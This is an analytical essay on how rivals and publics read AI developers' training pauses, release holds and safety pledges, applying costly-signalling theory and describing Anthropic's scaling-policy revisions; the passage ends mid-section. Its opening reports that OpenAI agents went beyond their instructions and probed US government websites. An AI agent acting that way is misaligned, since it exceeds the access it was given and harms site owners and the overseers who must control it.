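# How Rivals and Publics Interpret an AI Developer's Unilateral Restraint

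## What unilateral restraint is and the three ways it is read

In late September 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had stopped training its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, hours after it disclosed that some of its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). The experts interviewed by the Russian business broadcaster BFM.ru for *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* doubted that OpenAI would really give its competitors time, and said that publicity might be part of the motive.

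Unilateral restraint means that a company or a state refrains from something it could do, without an agreement that binds others to do the same. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer could have gone ahead. If it lacked the chips or its last attempt had failed, it was not exercising restraint. And because nobody else has to stop, the developer seems to be giving its competitors an advantage, which makes people look for a hidden reason.

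### What a developer gives up when it stops

A frontier developer is one of the few companies building the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or its rival Anthropic. These models are programs whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers. To train a model, the developer runs it on text or tasks using many thousands of specialised chips, scores the results, and repeatedly shifts the numbers a little towards values that would have scored better. In one stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed.

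A finished model needs no further training to run, so a company can stop training and keep selling. OpenAI's September pause stopped only internal development work, while ChatGPT and the paid interface for programmers worked as normal, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business daily.

A developer that pauses loses time, and leads in this industry are short. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI expected that advanced hacking ability would not stay with a few American labs for long, since "techniques spread, competitors adapt, research gaps narrow". New models also follow one another quickly. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026, and OpenAI had lined up its successor by the end of the month, according to 新智元's *踩刹车，但OpenAI要再融2000亿* (2026), a Chinese technology report. If a developer is three months ahead and its rivals keep up their pace, it loses about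 a sixth of its lead in a two-week pause. The loss may be larger because developers use their current models to help build the next ones, though nobody outside the companies can estimate that effect well.

### Forms of restraint

News reports tend to use "slowing down" for several different things. Only two of them, pausing training and holding back a release, change what the developer does today.

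In a training pause, a developer stops or postpones training its most capable models. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and postponed its largest planned run for longer (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In a release hold, the developer finishes a model but withholds it from the public. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra a few days after the September announcement, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). A hold can also be partial, with a few chosen partners using the model before everyone else.

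A developer that pauses gives up progress, though it may still earn money from its existing products. A developer that holds a model back gives up sales, but it can still study the model and train the next one. A competitor afraid of falling behind should find a pause much more reassuring than a hold.

A developer can pledge in advance to stop under certain conditions. In its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI committed to put safeguards in place during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not it plans to release the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development among the features that developers' safety policies share. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* also lists being prepared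 to pause development or deployment among its practices for companies.

Publishing such a pledge does not immediately change how a company runs its computers, though it may constrain the company later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra, as its framework required, when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. That slowdown was a new act and should be judged separately from the pledge.

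A conditional pledge is a promise to slow down only if named others do so too. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved in that direction in September 2026, when he discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. Discussing a coordinated pause falls short of promising one. Even a firm conditional pledge depends on the others. If one of them declines, the developer that made it carries on and has lost nothing.

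The last form is a call for everyone to slow down, such as the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September 2026, which Altman then backed. A call can help lead to rules or an agreement, and it may embarrass a company that later speeds up, but it commits nobody to anything. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health at the University of Sheffield, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see."

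### Sincerity, weakness, strategy

Observers explain restraint in three main ways. Some believe it is sincere, meaning that the developer fears the danger it names and would rather lose time than run the risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre it was "great news" that companies would stop a release when safety tests fall short, but he did not want such choices to depend only on a company's voluntary process.

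Others read restraint as weakness. They suspect that the developer cannot keep up and is citing safety to hide a shortage of chips or money, or a training run that went badly. Siddiqui's reporting gives this suspicion some support. OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity, in the same days that it was weighing a coordinated pause. After the August pause, a Chinese internet user asked whether stopping "for safety" would become the laboratories' standard excuse for disappointing training runs. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, remarked that it is hard to tell from outside the company whether a pause is for safety or because of a disappointing run.

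People who read the restraint as strategic assume that the developer could continue but expects to gain more by stopping. The gain might be publicity, a reputation for having built something frighteningly powerful, or rules that burden competitors more than the developer. 刘 quoted some commenters who dismissed the August pause as fashionable marketing.

If the readings differed only in tone there would be little point in arguing over them. They lead to different expectations about what the developer will do next:

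| What to watch | If sincere | If weak | If strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| When work resumes | When the safeguards it named are ready | When the chips, money or working method arrive | Once it has won the attention or the concession it wanted |
| A rival speeds up | It stays stopped, at least for a while | It stays stopped, because it has no choice | It restarts, or lobbies for rules that bind the rival |
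| Outsiders ask to inspect | It lets them in, since evidence helps its case | It refuses, since they would find the shortfall | It shows them whatever flatters it |
| The next model | Late, with changed safeguards | Late and disappointing | Roughly on time, with more publicity |

These are tendencies, and a clever or frightened company will depart from some of them. For example, a sincere developer may refuse inspection to protect trade secrets. Sincere and weak developers also behave the same way in the second row, so a developer that keeps holding back while a rival races ahead has mainly given evidence that its restraint isn't strategic.

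The announcement itself is usually weak evidence of why a developer is holding back. It should change an observer's mind only if one kind of developer was more likely to make it than another. A frightened company, a struggling one and a calculating one might each announce a two-week pause in nearly the same words. An observer who thinks all three were equally likely to do so should not change their view of the developer.

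The circumstances surrounding an act of restraint can also fit all three readings. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, put off selling shares to the public and supported a slowdown while in early talks to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, 新智元 reported, drawing on Bloomberg. Altman said he wanted to make the company's central decisions without the outside pressure that a listed company faces, which is consistent with sincerity. 新智元 also described the deal as bridge financing in place of the share sale, and someone who saw the restraint as weakness could point out that companies seek bridge financing when they need cash. Someone who saw it as strategy could note that it had not hurt the valuation.

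The readings can also be true together. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and also that more of its researchers would leave without a pause. His argument gives OpenAI both a sincere motive and a self-interested one. A company already short of chips loses less by acting on its fears, so weakness can make sincere restraint easier. A company that is truly afraid will still want credit for stopping. For anyone deciding how to respond, the mix of motives matters less than whether the restraint would last if the convenient motive disappeared.

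### Who has to decide, and what

Rival developers must choose soonest whether to stop too, carry on, or use the pause to win customers and staff. To decide, they have to guess how long the pause will last, because there is little reason to match one that will end within a week. Their statements are a poor guide to what they will do. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, Axios reported, but within weeks the company disclosed that it had also paused some training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

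A rival state has to decide whether to urge its own companies on or explore limits on both sides. It also has to judge whether a foreign company's pause reveals anything about that company's government. The home government can write the restraint into law for everyone, leave it to the company, or push the company to continue for fear of foreign competition. If it misjudges the company's motive, it may dismiss a sincere fear that is evidence about the danger from the people closest to it, or pass a law drafted to the company's wishes that mostly serves the company.

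Voters cannot inspect a training run, so they have to decide whom to believe and whether the danger is serious enough to demand laws. Investors decide whether to fund a delay. Employees decide whether to stay, leave or speak out, and unlike voters, they can compare the public explanation with what they see at work.

An announcement of restraint is hard to word because all of these people hear the same one. 刘 reported that after the August pause, Altman added that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones. This could reassure investors, but it could also lead a competitor to conclude that OpenAI was giving up nothing for the time being.

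### The arms comparison

The closest longer record of how rivals respond to restraint comes from governments that renounced weapons or weapons tests. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons on its own in 1958. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and promised in 2022 to end destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Each time, a rival had to choose between matching the step, exploiting it and ignoring it. For the older cases, historians can compare what the rival said in public with what it did, and sometimes with what its leaders said to each other in private. Nobody can make those comparisons yet for AI pauses that are a few months old.

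The comparison is loose, because a government that renounces a weapon binds everyone under its command, while OpenAI's pause bound only OpenAI. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, warned in a brief on signalling in AI that companies may have motives that conflict with those of their home state and may weigh costs differently from governments. Beijing could have learned very little about American policy from the September pause. According to Condon, President Donald Trump told reporters in the same days that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead.

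Withholding software also differs from giving up weapons. A state that scraps its warheads needs factories, materials and time to replace them. A trained model is a file, so a developer that withholds it can still release it later, and a thief can copy it. Competitors can also develop something similar independently. One developer's restraint is therefore more likely to delay a capability than to remove it.

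A pause can also end at short notice. OpenAI's ran from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The company announced the pause several days after it began, so a rival had about a week to respond before it ended. OpenAI also said that it expected to "hit pause" again, according to Condon. A series of short pauses is much more like a moratorium on nuclear tests, which a government can lift whenever it likes, than like the scrapping of an arsenal.

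## How a cost can make restraint believable

A company that can end its pause at any time may still reveal something by pausing, if a company with other motives would have been less willing to pause. Game theorists call an actor's hidden motives or situation its type. A costly signal is an act whose burden one type would accept more readily than another. Economists developed the idea for job markets, and political scientists then applied it to threats of war and promises of peace.

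### What tells a sincere sender from an opportunist

The economist Michael Spence published the founding model of costly signalling in 1973. In the model, employers can see whether an applicant has a degree but not how productive the applicant is. Spence assumed that education adds nothing to productivity, as Quek notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Employers can still use a degree to judge productivity if less able students find it harder to earn. Suppose graduates earn an extra $100,000 over a career, and that the degree costs an able student $60,000 in fees and effort and a less able one $130,000. Only the able student enrols, so employers are right to pay graduates more. If the course became so easy that it cost the less able student $90,000, both would enrol and employers could no longer use the degree to distinguish between them.

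Senders can also differ in what they gain from being believed. Let B_s be the value of being believed to a sincere developer, and B_o its value to an opportunist that would pause only for some advantage. Each must pay the same sunk cost c, a price due at once whatever happens later. Each pauses only if the benefit exceeds the cost, so the pause tells them apart only if

B_o < c < B_s.

Suppose being believed is worth $300 million to a sincere developer, because rivals might slow down too and reduce a danger it fears. It is worth $100 million to an opportunist that wants good press. If a pause costs $20 million, both will pause and observers can't tell them apart. If it costs $200 million, only the sincere developer will pause. If it costs $400 million, neither will, and observers might wrongly conclude that neither is worried. A statement of concern is cheap talk, meaning that it costs nothing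 to make, so anyone with something to gain will make it.

A sincere developer also gains from the pause itself, even if no one is watching, because pausing avoids a risk the developer believes is real. If avoiding that risk is worth S to the developer, it will give up as much as B_s + S to pause, which makes it easier to distinguish from an opportunist.

It is harder to rule out that a developer paused because it was struggling. A developer with no chips for its next training run loses almost nothing by stopping, however large the loss looks from outside. A pause that looks like a large sacrifice can therefore be good evidence against a strategic motive without doing much to rule out weakness.

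### How far one pause should move an observer

In practice, no type of developer always pauses or never pauses, so observers have to work with probabilities. They can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a pause should change their beliefs. They multiply the prior probability of each type by the probability that this type would have paused, then divide each product by the sum of all the products so that the new probabilities add up to one.

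Suppose that, before a developer pauses, an observer thinks it is sincere with probability 0.3, weak with probability 0.3 and strategic with probability 0.4. The observer thinks a sincere developer would pause in these circumstances with probability 0.6, a weak one with probability 0.3 and a strategic one with probability 0.1.

| Step | Sincere | Weak | Strategic | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the pause | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
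| Chance that this type would pause | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Multiply the two | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Divide by 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The sum, 0.31, is the probability the observer gave to a pause before it happened. The observer's belief in a type rises if that type's chance of pausing was higher than 0.31. The probability that the developer is sincere nearly doubles, and the probability that it is strategic falls by two thirds. The probability that it is weak hardly changes, because a weak developer's chance of pausing was about 0.31. To tell sincerity from weakness, the observer needs another kind of evidence, such as whether the company had chips ready to use.

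The cost of a pause affects the second row. Suppose a pause cost so little that a strategic developer would pause half the time. The products become 0.18, 0.09 and 0.20, which sum to 0.47, and the new beliefs are 0.38, 0.19 and 0.43. The observer still thinks strategy is the most likely explanation, and is slightly more confident of it than before.

The weak point is the probabilities in the second row, because nobody has a long record of AI developers pausing for known reasons. Two careful people can choose different numbers and so disagree about the same pause. Even if they choose the same numbers, the one who starts out more distrustful will end up more distrustful.

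### Four ways to pay

The political scientist James Fearon brought costly signals into the study of foreign policy. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes sinking costs, for example by mobilising troops, from tying hands, which means making a commitment that the public at home will punish the leader for breaking. Every leader who sinks a cost bears it, but a leader who ties their hands bears a cost only if they break the commitment.

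Fearon also conjectured that a weak signal can backfire, because a sender with conviction would have sent a stronger one. By that logic, a developer that could sustain a two-month stop but stops for only two days might look less worried than if it had only issued a warning.

Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, saw that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the sender's later conduct changes that cost. Combining these two distinctions gives four mechanisms. CSET's 2023 brief on signalling in AI, by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (the former OpenAI board member), contains examples of each.

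| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | AI examples in the brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Licensing rules for algorithms; large investments in testing facilities |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models; votes in international bodies |
| Instalment costs | Later, often bit by bit | No | Continuing verification of AI systems; tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
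| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret; alternative design principles |

Quek illustrates instalment costs with a government that builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory. Construction is a sunk cost, but the government must then guard and run the base every year. Instalments are less certain than sunk costs, because the sender may stop paying them. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also counted Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot Claude as an instalment cost.

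Reducible costs are the least intuitive kind. In one of Quek's examples, someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more believable if they have already packed, because packing is only worth the effort if they leave. Similarly, a government that builds bomb shelters in a crisis makes its threat to fight more believable, because the shelters would reduce its losses in a war.

Real signals usually mix these costs, as OpenAI's September 2026 pause did. The days before the announcement were a sunk cost, and the remaining days were instalments that OpenAI could have cut short. By promising to wait for additional safeguards, the company tied its hands a little, since at least its employees could notice a premature restart. Whatever it spent on those safeguards was partly a reducible cost, because a developer that intends to be careful will use them, while one that plans to switch them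 off has mostly wasted its money.

Some costly measures are weaker signals of motive than they look. A testing facility, for example, helps any company that wants its product to work, so an opportunist might build one too. Spending is evidence of motive only when it exceeds what a developer unworried about risk would have spent anyway.

### Reassurance needs a step of the right size

Much of this theory concerns threats, where the sender wants to seem willing to fight. A developer that pauses usually wants to convince its rivals that it will not exploit them if they slow down too. Political scientists call this reassurance. Andrew Kydd's central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that reassurance can work if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

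Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a simple version of Kydd's model. Two players meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. For AI developers, this could mean holding back or racing ahead. Neither player knows whether the other is benign or hostile.

| What happens | Payoff if benign | Payoff if hostile |
|---|---|---|
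| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| The player defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| The player cooperates, the other defects | −1 | −1 |

A benign player likes mutual cooperation best, and a hostile one would rather exploit a partner that cooperates. The second meeting has the payoffs in the table, and the first has the same payoffs multiplied by α, so a small α means a small first step. Trust, written t, is the probability that the other player is benign.

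Suppose that benign players cooperate in the first meeting and hostile ones defect. A hostile player could pretend to be benign by cooperating. This lowers its payoff by α whatever the other player does, since it gets 1 instead of 2 or −1 instead of 0. But a benign partner will then trust it in the second meeting, where it can defect and get 2. The other player is benign with probability t, so the average gain from this later defection is 2t. A hostile player therefore does better by not pretending when α is greater than 2t.

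A benign player gains α by cooperating with another benign player and loses α by cooperating with a hostile one. When trust, t, is below one half, the player loses α(1 − 2t) on average by cooperating. It accepts this loss for the same later gain of 2t if α is less than 2t/(1 − 2t).

With trust at one third, the first step must therefore be worth between two thirds of the later stakes and twice those stakes. A hostile player would also take a smaller step to appear benign, and a benign player would not risk a larger one. Both types gain equally from being believed in this model, but they act differently because the hostile player loses more by cooperating, just as Spence's weaker students find a degree harder to earn.

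As long as any trust remains, some size of first step can reassure a rival. Kydd concluded that genuine security seekers can always reassure each other, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range of steps that work becomes very narrow when trust is low. With trust at one tenth, the first step must be worth between 0.20 and 0.25 of the later stakes, and a sender that misjudged its rival's trust even slightly would choose a step outside that range. The stakes for AI developers are also much harder to measure than stakes set out in a table. A two-day pause is probably too short, since almost any developer could copy it, and a two-year pause could ruin a sincere company. Nobody has shown what length between the two would work.

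### Why honest restraint is usually expensive

A leader who means to fight can often say so in public without giving anything up, but honest reassurance usually requires a sacrifice, as Yoder argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026). A government that cuts its army to calm one neighbour is also weaker against all the others. So is one that refuses an easy expansion, or buys defensive weapons when offensive ones would be more efficient. Sincere governments therefore hesitate to send strong signals, and insincere governments can easily copy the weak ones they do send.

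AI developers have the same difficulty with third parties. If OpenAI stops training to reassure Anthropic, it also loses ground to Google and to Chinese laboratories outside the exchange. A sincere developer might therefore reasonably pause for less time than its fears would justify, and so look like an opportunist.

Shifts in power make restraint even harder to interpret. A rising state has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it intends to do later. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, when some American observers pointed out that even a hostile China would cooperate, because cooperation let it keep growing without provoking opposition. Similarly, a developer that is behind benefits if everyone holds back until it catches up, so its support for a slowdown is weak evidence of how it would act in the lead.

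Observers may also misread which issue a signal is about. Yoder notes that China could be acting in the South China Sea to gain resources or to control shipping, and that the United States cares much more about one than the other. OpenAI's September pause came after its agents strayed onto government websites. The company could have feared powerful AI in general, or only another embarrassing security failure. If it feared only the latter, a rival would learn much less about whether OpenAI would give up a decisive lead.

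### When the worst sender gains most from being believed

The separating condition assumes that being believed is worth more to the sincere sender. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe a setting where the opposite holds. They ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if AI gave it overwhelming military superiority. If it can't convince them, a frightened rival might attack first. The paper is about a state that keeps building AI and promises not to exploit it, which differs from a company pausing training.

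The model in its appendix has three steps. First, the United States, which is either restrained or aggressive and alone knows which, chooses how large a signal m to send. Its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose w. If there is no war, the United States gains its superiority and decides whether to use it. Using it is worth V_D to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If the United States uses it, the rival loses V_B, which is more than w.

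Suppose the signal is a sunk cost. A restrained government gains w from being believed, because it avoids a war. An aggressive one gains w + V_D, because it avoids the war and then dominates its rival. In the terms used earlier, B_o is larger than B_s, so no cost c can be both above B_o and below B_s. If avoiding war is worth 10 and dominance is worth 50, the restrained government will accept a cost of up to 10 to send the signal, and the aggressive one up to 60. Any cost that deters the aggressive government therefore also deters the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since both types incur them whatever they do later.

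Tied hands can also work, but in a different way. The government incurs the cost m only if it breaks its promise, so an aggressive government keeps the promise if m is at least as large as V_D. Both types then make the same promise and keep it, so the rival can't tell which type it faces but no longer needs to. A reducible cost has the same effect if the government can recover it only by keeping the promise. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large stock of American AI chips in another jurisdiction. The United States could use them remotely, and its hosts could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise.

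It is hard to make m large enough. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem: a penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. By then, foreign governments might have lost the means to punish it, and American voters might not want to punish a broken promise to an adversary if breaking it helped the United States. The evidence on voters is mixed. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that the prospect of public punishment can make assurances credible. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or not at all.

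Their type shift problem is that the sender may change, because leaders leave office and power may alter those who stay. If a restrained government turns aggressive with probability p before the decisive moment, the rival's expected loss from waiting is p × V_B, where V_B is its loss from being overrun. The rival holds off only if this is no more than w, the cost of war, so p must be no greater than w/V_B. If being overrun would be ten times as bad as a war, the reassurance fails once the risk of change exceeds one in ten. The formula assumes that the new leaders would break the promise, but a penalty large enough to restrain the original aggressive type would restrain them too, unless they valued dominance even more.

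Patell and Guest are less pessimistic than their equations alone would suggest, because the hardest case assumes a rival that is sure the United States will gain superiority. A real rival would doubt that such superiority is possible, and several modest measures together might reassure it enough to keep it from attacking.

### From a state's promise to a company's pause

The result about sunk costs applies only in part, because it depends on how much an opportunist gains from being believed. If no rival is going to follow a pause, an opportunist gets publicity and perhaps some goodwill from regulators, and a moderate cost can deter it. If rivals would also pause, the opportunist could wait for them to stop and then restart first. In the earlier example, that might raise the value of being believed from $100 million to $500 million, well above the sincere developer's $300 million. A pause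 is therefore most believable when no rival is expected to match it, and it attracts more opportunists as rivals become more likely to follow.

Unlike the restrained government in the model, a sincere developer also places a value, S, on avoiding the danger. If S is also $300 million, the developer will pay up to $600 million, so a pause costing between $500 million and $600 million would again distinguish it from an opportunist, who would not pay that much. This works only if S is large enough to make up for the opportunist's larger prize.

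The power shift problem applies to AI developers almost unchanged. A developer that stops for two weeks after a security incident has not shown whether it would stop if continuing was likely to give it a lead that no rival could close. It could copy the escrow idea by depositing money or chips with an outside body and forfeiting them if it restarted early. For a company discussing a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, as OpenAI was that autumn, the deposit would have to be very large.

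Type shift, a change in an actor's motives after it has signaled them, is probably a bigger problem for companies than for states. A chief executive can leave within days, and a developer that sells shares to the public gains owners who never shared its founders' fears. But a company that wrongly trusts a rival's pause loses some market position and can resume its own development when it notices. A state that wrongly trusts another may lose its independence, so it should demand far more certainty.

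### Whether people respond as the theory expects

In experiments, senders have behaved more as the theory predicts than receivers have. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) tested a game in which a small sunk cost should, in theory, separate determined senders from bluffers. Senders randomly assigned to be more determined were more likely to pay the cost, but receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. Threats that cost nothing deterred 51% of receivers in an online sample and 56% in a laboratory sample at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

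Quek later tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
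| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost improved credibility only when the sender could recover it by keeping its word. For the other three mechanisms, low-cost threats scored slightly lower than threats with no cost. Fearon's conjecture predicts a difference in this direction, but chance could explain the ones observed. High sunk costs clearly improved credibility. The gain from high instalment costs over no cost was too small to distinguish from chance.

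The averages in the first column run from 3.11 to 4.45, though none of the four threats carried a cost and they should have scored about the same. Since Quek assigned people to the mechanisms at random, the wording presumably caused the gap. The gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in every mechanism except reducible costs. A company's choice of words may matter about as much as the cost it bears, at least to members of the public who know nothing else about the company.

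Experienced politicians take notice of costs. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, report a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament in which both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved the members thought a sender was. The credibility the members gave a signal varied more with their general outlook on foreign policy than with their military or political experience.

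These studies concerned threats. The closest test of reassurance is a laboratory experiment by Yoder and Haynes, in which 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, played Kydd's game for money. They played repeatedly with randomly chosen partners over 18 sessions, producing 8,046 observations, about 25 per player. Yoder and Haynes varied the level of trust and the size of the first step, from a fifth of the later stakes to twice those stakes. After the first meeting, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

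Kydd's mechanism appeared clearly in the results. When the first step was smallest, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move was weak evidence that a player was benign. When the first step was largest, they made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves, but many benign players were unwilling to risk cooperating. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second meeting after a medium-sized first step.

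The players still cooperated far less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, every benign pair should have ended up cooperating. Where trust was low, 60–80% of these pairs failed to cooperate, even with a first step of reasonable size. These conditions were favourable, because the players knew the exact payoffs and the exact odds that their partner was benign, both of which a rival laboratory has to guess.

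People may also be quicker to believe in hostility than in goodwill. In the survey experiment in Kim's *Quick on the Draw* (2022), a representative sample of Americans read about a foreign state moving its troops. They took it as convincing evidence of hostility when the state mobilised a small part of its army, but did not see it as conciliatory when the state withdrew even a large part. If people judge AI companies the same way, a developer could lose more trust by restarting early than it had gained by stopping.

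## Pledges to stop, and what withdrawing them tells observers

A pledge to stop constrains a developer only if breaking it would harm the developer more than keeping it. An AI company has no voters to punish it, so the threat has to come from employees who might quit or speak out, customers who might switch, and officials who might respond with laws.

Suppose a pause would cost a developer $5 billion in sales and lost ground, and openly breaking its pledge to pause would cost $8 billion in lost staff, customers and goodwill. Keeping the pledge would then be less expensive than breaking it. But AI companies write their own pledges and can revise them. If revising the pledge and publishing a well-argued explanation would cost only $1 billion in goodwill, the developer will do that instead. The strength of the pledge therefore depends on the least expensive way out of it, and an observer who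 considers only the penalty for an open breach will trust it too much.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at level 2. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

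Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months and whenever their effective computing power had grown fourfold. If a test showed that a model was approaching the next level and the safeguards for that level weren't ready, the company would stop training. More generally, it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, it called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

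Anthropic backed the promise with some internal rules. A designated officer would report to the board every quarter on the company's compliance. Any change to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second governing body, and the company had to publish the change before acting on it. These rules made it hard to withdraw the promise quietly, but they did little to hinder an open withdrawal, since no outside body could refuse it and the company did not have to give any minimum notice.

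Anthropic's promise had an exception from the beginning, and the company widened it. Williams and Freund trace the wording from version to version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | When it need not |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A model is close to a level whose safeguards are not ready | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
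| 2.0, October 2024 | A model reaches a dangerous capability and adequate safeguards are not ready | A rival reaches the same capability, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained; or all its close rivals can make that case and Anthropic cannot match them | Any other situation |
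| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, and it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | At its own discretion |

By late 2024, the promise already depended on what rivals did, although the exception was in a footnote and many readers missed it. Anthropic also loosened smaller requirements and explained each change in a log. It lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated its level 3 safeguards, it decided that they did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders.

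### What changed in February 2026, and why

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The demanding safeguards are now mostly recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept the safeguards it already had. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a nonbinding "roadmap" of safety goals on which it would grade itself.

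Two conditional promises to delay remain. One applies if Anthropic is clearly ahead, and the other applies if all its close rivals are demonstrably careful. Neither promise applies when several developers are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation the company said it was preparing for.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It wrote that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for action by others. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation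 and that no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. Its example was protection against theft by the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND describes as currently impossible.

Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold. An announcement could oblige the company to install very costly safeguards or even to pause. Any pledge has this weakness when the company making it also runs the tests, and outsiders can rely less on the company's account of its own models as the consequences get harsher.

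These reasons are coherent, but most were foreseeable in 2023. Rivals existed then, and Anthropic already expected that some later safeguards would need research breakthroughs. A week after Anthropic published its first version, the nonprofit METR wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. So the revision is better evidence of a promise that Anthropic was unwilling to carry out alone than of a change in the facts.

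### How observers explained it

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, called Anthropic's revision "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". She said the company had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and was dropping it because it no longer served the company's interests. In her view, Anthropic's policies had always concentrated on distant catastrophes and neglected the harm that existing chatbots do.

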